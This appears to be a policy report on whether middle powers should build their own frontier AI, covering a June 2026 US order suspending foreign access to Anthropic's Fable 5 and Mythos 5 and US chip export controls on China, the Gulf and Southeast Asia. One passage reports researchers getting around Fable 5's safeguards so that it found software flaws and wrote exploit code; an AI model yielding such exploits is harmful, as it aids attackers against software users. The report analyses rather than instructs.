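Supporters of pooling disagree about what a partial success would be worth. Abecassis and colleagues say even a project that missed the frontier would have value, because it would bring back researchers, create useful data and teach governments how advanced AI works. Leicht thinks only reaching the frontier could justify the price. He is right about a $500 billion project, because a government that wanted only skilled people and a fallback model could pursue those directly and spend much less.

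## Does protection by a stronger power reduce the wish to build?

Few middle powers could pay for frontier training capacity alone, so most rely on American models, and many also rely on American forces for defense. In 2026 the United States cut its closest allies off from two leading models while its commitments to defend them remained in force.

### Two promises, and two ways they restrain

Security guarantees and access guarantees can both discourage an ally from building its own frontier model by meeting needs the model would serve. South Korea has less military need for one if American forces will use American AI to defend the country, and less economic need if Korean banks and hospitals can count on using the best American models.

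A promise of protection could also restrain an ally because the patron can threaten to withdraw it. The more an ally relies on American troops or American AI models, the more it risks by starting a project that the US government dislikes.

| Promise | Need it can meet | What the patron can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | Defence against a stronger enemy | Troops, intelligence, weapons, the promise itself |
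| Access guarantee | Use of the best models by companies, hospitals and cyber defenders | Models, chips, cloud services |

An ally's reason for holding back affects how it responds when its trust in the United States falls. If it held back because American models met its needs, it should start to build once it doubts that it can keep access to them. If it held back for fear of losing American protection, it may become more cautious, because it now has better evidence that the United States will carry out a threat. A government can have both motives, and its finance ministry may also object to the cost of building.

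### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its scheme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

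On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

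The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took a leading model away from allied users without keeping this particular ability from anyone.

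The order took the form of an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled export, and for years it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner, including civilians in countries such as Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

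On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members.

Foreign users got the model back, but with no guarantee that they could keep it. As a condition of its return, Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

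Foreign users may have regained access to Anthropic's models sooner because Americans had lost it too. More than 40 security experts, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, wrote to the government that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *G7*. The heads of Nvidia and Adobe were also pressing for the models' return. They would have had less reason to object if Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign users. A reliable nationality check would therefore make another cut-off easier to order and maintain, because the government could spare its own voters and companies.

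### Why being an ally did not help

Britain had an unusually good claim to an exemption because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that.

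According to Cybersecurity Italia, an unnamed official also told the New York Post that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would make no sense. Accounts conflict on what Britain asked for. Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to a Russian report, vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). The reports of a refusal rest on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with the exemptions of 26 June, which went only to American organisations and their staff, and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

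A refusal would not necessarily mean that Washington distrusted Britain, because if the model was dangerous, it was as dangerous there as anywhere else. Officials suggested that any relaxation of the ban would probably apply to all countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release "as soon as possible".

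That explanation gives allies little reassurance, because they can try to avoid a punishment by behaving well but can do nothing to prevent a cut-off unrelated to their behaviour. Leicht thinks the administration wanted to shut down the model for domestic reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available. A security guarantee does not affect such a decision, because the people making it are not considering which countries are allies.

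Allied governments then tried to negotiate better access. At the G7 summit in Evian, which opened on 15 June, they discussed giving "trusted partners" wider access to advanced American models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to a source in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. A week later, Washington had made no commitment. The EU, whose cybersecurity agency had lost access along with everyone else, also held talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. A contract with an American developer therefore secures only the access that the American government allows.

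### Britain loses early access and gets it back

In the autumn Britain had a second, narrower dispute with Washington. Under voluntary agreements, developers let AISI test their new models before release. Britain gets early warning of what the models can do, and the developers get a skilled outside check.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed early testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost early access altogether.

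Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. These included Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6 models, all launched on 22 September. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the administration wanted time to secure American systems before its partners received the models. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

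The White House then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) cites The Telegraph's 11 October report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring it about.

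In these talks, Britain could offer model testing that most allies cannot. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests the leading developers' models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, so American companies lose a useful service when they cannot use it. Even so, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

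In his speech of 12 October, he also argued that Britain should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain still wanted to build more after recovering its access. We would expect this if doubt about a guarantee outlasts the interruption that caused it, but British ministers were already arguing for more domestic development before June.

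### Would Washington let its allies build?

It is harder to judge how far military protection would restrain an ally, because no middle power has yet made a full attempt to reach the frontier. The best available evidence is an informed guess by Leicht, who doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join his proposed project, partly because they need American security guarantees.

He expects American pressure to spread from AI to trade and military cooperation. South Korea would then have to weigh a share in a model that might exist in two years against protection it relies on now. A government that foresees this threat may decline to join, so American officials might never need to make it.

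But dependence on American protection alone cannot explain who would join. Leicht's most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, yet Canada, Australia and most EU members are also American allies. Canada may differ because its relations with Washington have worsened a lot, which Leicht cites as a sign of how fast such ties can decay. The EU is large enough to absorb some pressure. Australia is harder to explain, since it relies on American power in the Pacific much as Japan does. Japan and Britain may also have reasons to stay out that are largely unrelated to defence, such as the cost or the hope of a better deal on their own.

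Leicht thinks Britain would be the member most likely to qualify for a special offer if the United States tried to win members over individually. Britain's failure to get an exemption in June makes such an offer less attractive, because an exemption that Washington grants today can disappear with the next model. Leicht wonders who might join after one or two more cut-offs. If a patron often interrupts access to its models, its offers of access may gradually become less tempting to allies, even while its military protection still holds them back.

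The United States accepts some AI development by its allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Trump administration has criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry, even as it kept allies from using the most powerful models. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, offered in February to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. South Korea has produced its own capable models while relying on American protection.

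The AI systems these countries have built so far mostly run on American chips and do not threaten the American lead. A project that aimed to match the best American models would give Washington more reason to object. Leicht thinks chips would be the easiest input to withhold, because Nvidia, an American company, dominates the supply and has plenty of buyers at home. But Nvidia would probably lobby to keep selling, and American officials might leave the project alone as long as they expected it to fail.

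This suggests that the strongest pressure would come late, when the project began to succeed. By then its members would have spent much of the money, and they would lose a great deal by stopping. But the United States would find the project harder to stop, because the project would already have many of its chips and a trained staff.

American companies could put pressure on such a project earlier. Developers now use AI agents for much of their programming, so a newcomer would have to start by renting agents from the companies it hoped to catch up with. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models. An ally could therefore have secure access for its banks and hospitals but not for building a competitor.

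### Did the cut-off lead to more building?

The cut-off gave other governments a good reason to want their own models, and many politicians said so. According to Fortune (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". A French member of the European Parliament accused the United States of holding a "kill-switch" over essential technology, and a Dutch colleague called for European language models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call".

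Statements like these are easy to make. Better evidence would be a programme that a government decided on after 12 June, funded beyond its existing spending plans, and explicitly aimed at frontier training. The evidence would be stronger still if officials had named the cut-off as their reason.

Much of the building that people now link to the cut-off began before it. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, lists two British programmes and an EU package on technological sovereignty that were already public. Canada had also announced a plan in early June. Less than three weeks after the cut-off, Kerry published a count of about 135 sovereign AI projects with government funding in 46 countries, so almost all of them must have started before the cut-off.

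The table compares several public commitments with Leicht's estimate of $500 billion for a frontier programme.

| Programme | Timing | Public money | Share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | April 2026, before the cut-off | £500 million | Well under 1% |
| Britain's AI Hardware Plan | June 2026, before the cut-off | £1.1 billion | Well under 1% |
| EU gigafactories | Planned before the cut-off, tender opened in July | Up to €10 billion | About 2% |
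| Canada's investment in Cohere | After the cut-off | Up to $1.6 billion | About 0.3% at most |

The Canadian investment is the best candidate for an effect of the cut-off. It came later, it commits money, and Cohere trains its own models. But Canada already had a plan for AI, and a government seldom arranges an investment of that size in a few weeks. The cut-off may have made the investment larger or easier to defend in public without causing it. The sum could help one company a lot, but it would not pay for a frontier programme.

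The July tender for the gigafactories was a late step in a plan made before the cut-off, so it is weak evidence of a response to the cut-off. South Korea's models are no better as evidence, since the country was already producing them in 2025, when its access to American models was not in doubt.

These earlier programmes also show that good access had not removed the wish to build. Britain and the EU were paying for domestic AI even though their companies could use the best American models. Much of this spending served aims that access cannot meet, such as jobs, local languages and a domestic technology industry. But the amounts were small, so access may still have limited how much these governments were willing to spend.

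### Fallbacks and foreign models

The clearest changes after June were in purchasing. According to Tom's Hardware, France announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, and cited the loss of Anthropic's models as a reason. But Palantir's replacement will supply software for analysing data, which moves France no closer to training a frontier model.

Companies looked for backups. Stamos told The Verge that American firms were rushing to sign contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) also describes growing interest in open models but notes that the most capable ones are Chinese. A customer that loses trust in an American supplier may therefore turn to a Chinese model, which is free and available immediately, long before its own government could train a substitute. This may be the larger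 loss for the United States, which wants the world to use American AI.

Backups are also a sensible response to an interruption as short as the one in June, which cut foreign users off from Fable 5 for about 19 days. If losing access for a full year cost the EU 3% of its output, as the last section's invented figure assumes, 19 days would cost about 0.16% of a year's output. Leicht's project would cost about 0.7% of GDP a year, so the EU would need to expect four or five such interruptions every year for the project to pay for itself as insurance. Even the 0.16% estimate overstates the damage, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained available.

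The case for building depends much more on the chance of a long cut-off, and the events of June are mixed evidence about that chance. The American government stopped foreign access overnight, on a legal theory that no court had tested and without consulting its allies. It then came under pressure from American companies and reversed itself within three weeks. A cautious government could reasonably conclude that short cut-offs are likely and long ones less likely. It would then want several suppliers and a tolerable fallback model more than a frontier programme. A government that expects AI to become a central military technology would worry more about a long cut-off, because the United States would have a stronger reason to keep its best models at home.

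### How long will the anger last?

Kerry compares the cut-off with the crisis over American surveillance in 2013, when he was acting US Secretary of Commerce. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about how American agencies collected foreigners' messages from internet companies. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied to everyone else that it applied to them. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet, and customers looked for European providers.

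The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. A third is under review. Kerry expects the loss of trust in American AI to do similar harm.

Yet Europe still depends on American technology. The 2013 crisis produced new laws and court rulings, but it changed what governments bought much less. The British government spends 90% of its cloud budget with large American companies, according to Mark Boost, head of the London cloud company Civo. Boost sells an alternative, so he has an interest in criticising this dependence, but recent contracts support his point. Britain's tax authority chose Amazon, and its defence ministry chose Google. The French defence company Thales is working with Google on a "sovereign cloud" for Germany.

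AI could turn out differently, because in June people lost a product they were using, whereas surveillance was a harm they couldn't see and the services kept working. But those users have since regained access, and the best American models are still the easiest to buy. In early July, advisers to Andy Burnham, who has since become Britain's prime minister, were working on a strategy to make the country less dependent on large American technology companies, Kahn reports. Three months later, his government was celebrating the return of its access to American models.

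It may be too early to see a larger effect. A government needs many months to design a programme, find the money and choose contractors. Most governments had settled their 2026 budgets before June, so the 2027 budget will be the first that many of them have written since the cut-off.

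## Do export controls keep others out or push them to build?

In June 2026 the United States withheld two AI models from its allies for 19 days. It has withheld advanced chips from China for four years, so the chip controls are a better test of how an actor responds when a supplier refuses to sell.

### Denial raises both the cost of building and the reward

Withholding chips makes frontier training slower or more expensive for the target, which must use weaker hardware, pay smugglers or wait until it can make its own chips. But a target that cannot buy chips also has more to gain from making them, and even if sales resume, it knows that they can stop again.

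The invented formula from the section on nuclear weapons shows how the two effects compete. The state with a doubtful patron rented a foreign frontier model because it would have gained only 53 from owning one, at a cost and risk of 60. If the supplier cuts it off, it loses the 15 it got from renting, and its gain from owning a model rises to 68.

| Supplier's policy | Gain from building | Cost and risk | Decision |
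|---|---|---|---|
| Sells freely | 53 | 60 | Forgo |
| Refuses to sell, which adds 5 to the cost | 68 | 65 | Build |
| Refuses to sell, which adds 20 to the cost | 68 | 80 | Forgo |

With these numbers, a weak control leads a customer to build instead of buy. To avoid that, a control has to add more than 8 to the cost, and more still if the target concludes that the supplier is an enemy. If the security value of the capability rose from 60 to 75, the gain from building would be 80, which would match the cost in the last row.

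Chip controls make it harder for the target country to train models, but they also reward anyone there who can make a substitute chip. The country may end up with less computing power at first and a stronger chip industry later.

### Controls and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes. Since then, companies that want to sell China any chip above certain technical limits have typically needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

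The first export limits were easy to get around. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too much on capping the speed of the links between chips, and manufacturers could meet that cap by adjusting the links alone. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links, until the government tightened the limits in October 2023.

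Another update, in December 2024, added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to those named on it. Some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The update also exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Similar controls elsewhere matter because a target can replace an American supplier more easily if other suppliers keep selling.

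In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule favoured 18 countries and limited how many advanced chips most others could import. It also restricted exports of advanced models' weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that week that it would not enforce the rule.

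The Diffusion Rule kept no chips from anyone, but it gave many countries a reason to worry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Chipmakers warned that buyers might turn to China. Microsoft and the chipmakers had sales to protect, but the European Commission also complained about the "second-tier status" the rule gave some EU members. In the formula's terms, the rule raised doubts about access without raising the cost of building.

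Chinese companies rented advanced American AI chips that they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. An October 2023 rule had banned exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether that covered renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

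The US government narrowed this gap with warnings. In May 2025 it told exporters to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, and said anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law. In June 2026 it issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026), lawyers saw this guidance mainly as a clarification of existing rules.

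### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales.

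Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. A data centre passes the threshold with 758 H100s, or with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, by National Law Review's count. The threshold is under 1% of the computing power of the largest AI installations, and less than half of the 26.9 million TPP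 that the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import each year without a licence.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked and share work. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, where the American government could cut it off more easily.

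Under the rule, a foreign data-centre operator that bought its chips legally now needs American permission to start providing Chinese customers with more computing than the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do.

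Chip sellers must obtain the checks that a data centre they supply has made on its own clients, including who owns or controls them. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, the government presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sellers must watch for customers from other countries who train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

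Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so a Malaysian company must wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need. Other parts of the rule make it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad. They also affect Israeli designers, who are eligible for only one of the two kinds of approval that let foundries make advanced chips for them without a licence.

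The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. It keeps American authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Washington can still regulate chips made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a bill to give BIS authority over remote access passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not become law. BIS also now says that exports to data centres used mainly by Chinese companies have needed a licence since 2023, and that companies that exported without one should report themselves. An operator that relied on the earlier advice has learned that its supplier's government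 may reinterpret the rules after the sale.

Domestic politics may have determined when the rule came out. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* reports that the administration had resisted further controls until a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned the week before, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the scandal. If he is right, customers in Malaysia could not have prevented the restrictions by behaving better.

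### Have the controls held China back?

The controls have made computing power scarce in China. Estimates in the first section put American computing power at 7 to 16 times China's. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is good evidence, because a founder has little reason to exaggerate the effect of a foreign government's sanctions. But the controls did not cause the whole gap, since American companies would probably have spent more on chips than Chinese ones even without them.

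Chinese developers also have more computing power than chip sales to China suggest. They use smuggled chips, which may provide a third of the country's compute, and rent chips in other countries. If the November rule is well enforced, it will restrict renting, but it may also make smuggling more profitable.

China's own chips have filled only part of the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That would provide far less computing power than OpenAI alone was using by the end of the year. Some of Huawei's supply was also made abroad. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors.

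Despite this shortage, the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. This gap in test scores may understate the effect of scarce chips, because a developer can train one strong model and still lack the hardware to serve it to many customers or run thousands of agents on research. The controls also took time to have an effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China during the controls' first year.

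### What was China already planning?

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the United States introduced its AI chip controls in October 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. American sanctions on two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, then gave China more reason to fear dependence by showing how much damage a loss of American parts could do.

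The best-known Chinese breakthrough also owes less to the 2022 controls than it seems. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. CSIS calls this the most dramatic example of American officials underestimating China, because SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre level the controls targeted. But TechInsights had reported in July 2022, before the controls, that SMIC was already shipping 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin mining, so the controls cannot have led SMIC to develop the process.

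Spending rose after the controls. The national fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two rounds together. American pressure probably caused some of the increase, but advanced chipmaking also becomes more expensive with each generation, so the figures don't show how much the pressure contributed.

The controls had a clearer effect on demand. Chinese AI developers used to prefer Nvidia's chips, regardless of their government's plans. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was lobbying against the controls at the time, but the share clearly fell. Customers who could no longer buy the best American chips did more for Huawei than a subsidy alone could have, because they gave it revenue and helped it improve its software.

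Beijing then chose to protect the new market for Chinese chips. Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Chinese regulators responded by questioning Nvidia about possible hidden tracking features and discouraging companies from buying the chip. China may have partly wanted to strengthen its bargaining position, but a government that only wanted more computing power would have welcomed the sales. The continued preference for Chinese chips after the United States partly reopened the market is the strongest evidence that export controls made China more determined to build its own.

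China has reacted with more restraint to the November rule. Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Two days later President Xi received President Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the official Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. China could retaliate strongly by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing needs to stop a spiral of new controls and avoid ending the trade truce.

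Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Selling older chips would take customers from Huawei while preserving an American lead. The H20 episode suggests that Beijing might refuse the chips for that reason, or accept only enough to cover what its own manufacturers could not supply.

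### The Gulf: chips with conditions

From 2023, American exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and most of the rest of the Middle East, but they could get one if the buyer met Washington's conditions. The main Emirati AI company, G42, had close links with Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

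In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved larger sales, allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or their equivalent. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Each allocation has at least 150 times the computing power that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Emirates became the first Arab state in A:5, a group of countries that face some of the lightest American export controls. The change opened the way for the Emirati government to receive AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026).

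This status may already be less valuable. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless only preapproved entities take part. Several other law firms list only the five countries in Southeast Asia and South America as covered by the rule. If Holland & Knight's reading is correct, Washington added a condition four months after removing the old ones.

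So far the Emirates have responded to pressure by changing suppliers. The bargain suited both sides because the Emirates could not hope to produce advanced chips themselves but could offer money, land and energy in return. The Emirates also had little reason to see the United States as a military enemy. Their case suggests that a credible threat to withhold chips can change an actor's behaviour if the supplier also makes a credible offer to sell them.

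Southeast Asia now faces pressure but is offered less in return. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction fell by nearly 20% the day after BIS released the November rule, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Singapore began talks with American officials and said it wanted legitimate companies to keep their access. Malaysia's trade minister had recently announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the rule, Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia is likely to build a substitute for Nvidia's chips, so both have strong reasons to cooperate. But they could still offer land and power to Chinese operators who bring Chinese chips, if China ever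 makes enough to export.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues for keeping AI capabilities out of dangerous hands. It focuses mainly on terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Threats of retaliation may not deter such people, so governments have to deny them access to these capabilities.

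The strategy treats advanced chips much as nuclear policy treats enriched uranium. Both are physical goods that few producers can make, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. Governments would track high-end chips, require licences to sell them, and inspect sites to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also have built-in features that confirm their location or disable them if they are stolen. Developers would protect model weights from theft and train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

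The argument for keeping chips from terrorist groups is stronger than the general case for holding back China. A terrorist group cannot respond to a chip ban by founding a chip industry, so the ban hinders it without making it stronger later. China and the United States also both have reason to fear such groups, just as the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

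The two aims can conflict, though. Tracking chips works best if China takes part, and China is less likely to do so if the United States uses the same system to limit China's supply. As the H20 dispute shows, a location check that helps an American inspector find a smuggled chip can look to a Chinese buyer like a foreign government's control over its data centre.

### Falling costs as a limit on denial

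Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the main case against trying to keep others out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that the first developer to reach a new capability spends a great deal, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly as chips and training methods improve, so more actors can afford it each year. To keep them all out, governments would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing power, and eventually monitor much of what ordinary people and companies do with computers.

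If a model takes 100,000 H100s to train today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, the same job would take about 11,000 chips after two years, 1,200 after four, and 400 after five. By then a Chinese company could train an equally capable model on rented hardware without reaching the November threshold. The rate is hypothetical, but something similar has already happened. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training took 2.8 million chip-hours. 758 chips could repeat that work in about five months, though DeepSeek's earlier experiments took more.

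Toner sees some value in the delay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which hospitals can strengthen their computer systems and governments can prepare for new biological threats. She thinks governments should concentrate on using this time well rather than trying to extend it indefinitely.

When the danger comes from a rival state, supporters of denial can argue with good reason that cheaper training also helps the leader. A country with ten times as many chips can use the same methods to train a better model. Falling costs will eventually let China match any particular American model, but they need not close the gap between the two countries' best models. Running AI also takes chips. A government that can train a strong model but run only a few thousand copies has much less military and economic power than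 one that can run millions.

This reply doesn't hold for a terrorist group, because the group needs only one sufficiently dangerous model and doesn't need to keep up with the leader. Toner's argument is therefore strongest for the actors that *Superintelligence Strategy* most aims to stop, except where the paper can show that a few extra years would prevent an attack. Published weights make the problem worse, since a group that can download a model doesn't have to train it.

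### When denial delays and when it hardens resolve

Export controls are most likely to delay a state or company that cannot make the missing input or buy it elsewhere. Malaysia and the Emirates are in this position with advanced chips. China is only partly in this position, because it can make weaker chips and has gained access to foreign ones through smugglers and rented data centres. Controls also work better against investors than against a government that fears for its security.

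Warning time also matters, because a target that learns of a control long before the supplier can enforce it can stock up and start on a substitute. The China controls had some of this weakness in their first year, since Chinese developers could still buy H800s. The Diffusion Rule gave an even clearer warning, because more than a hundred countries learned that the US government was willing to ration their chips but did not lose any chips under the rule.

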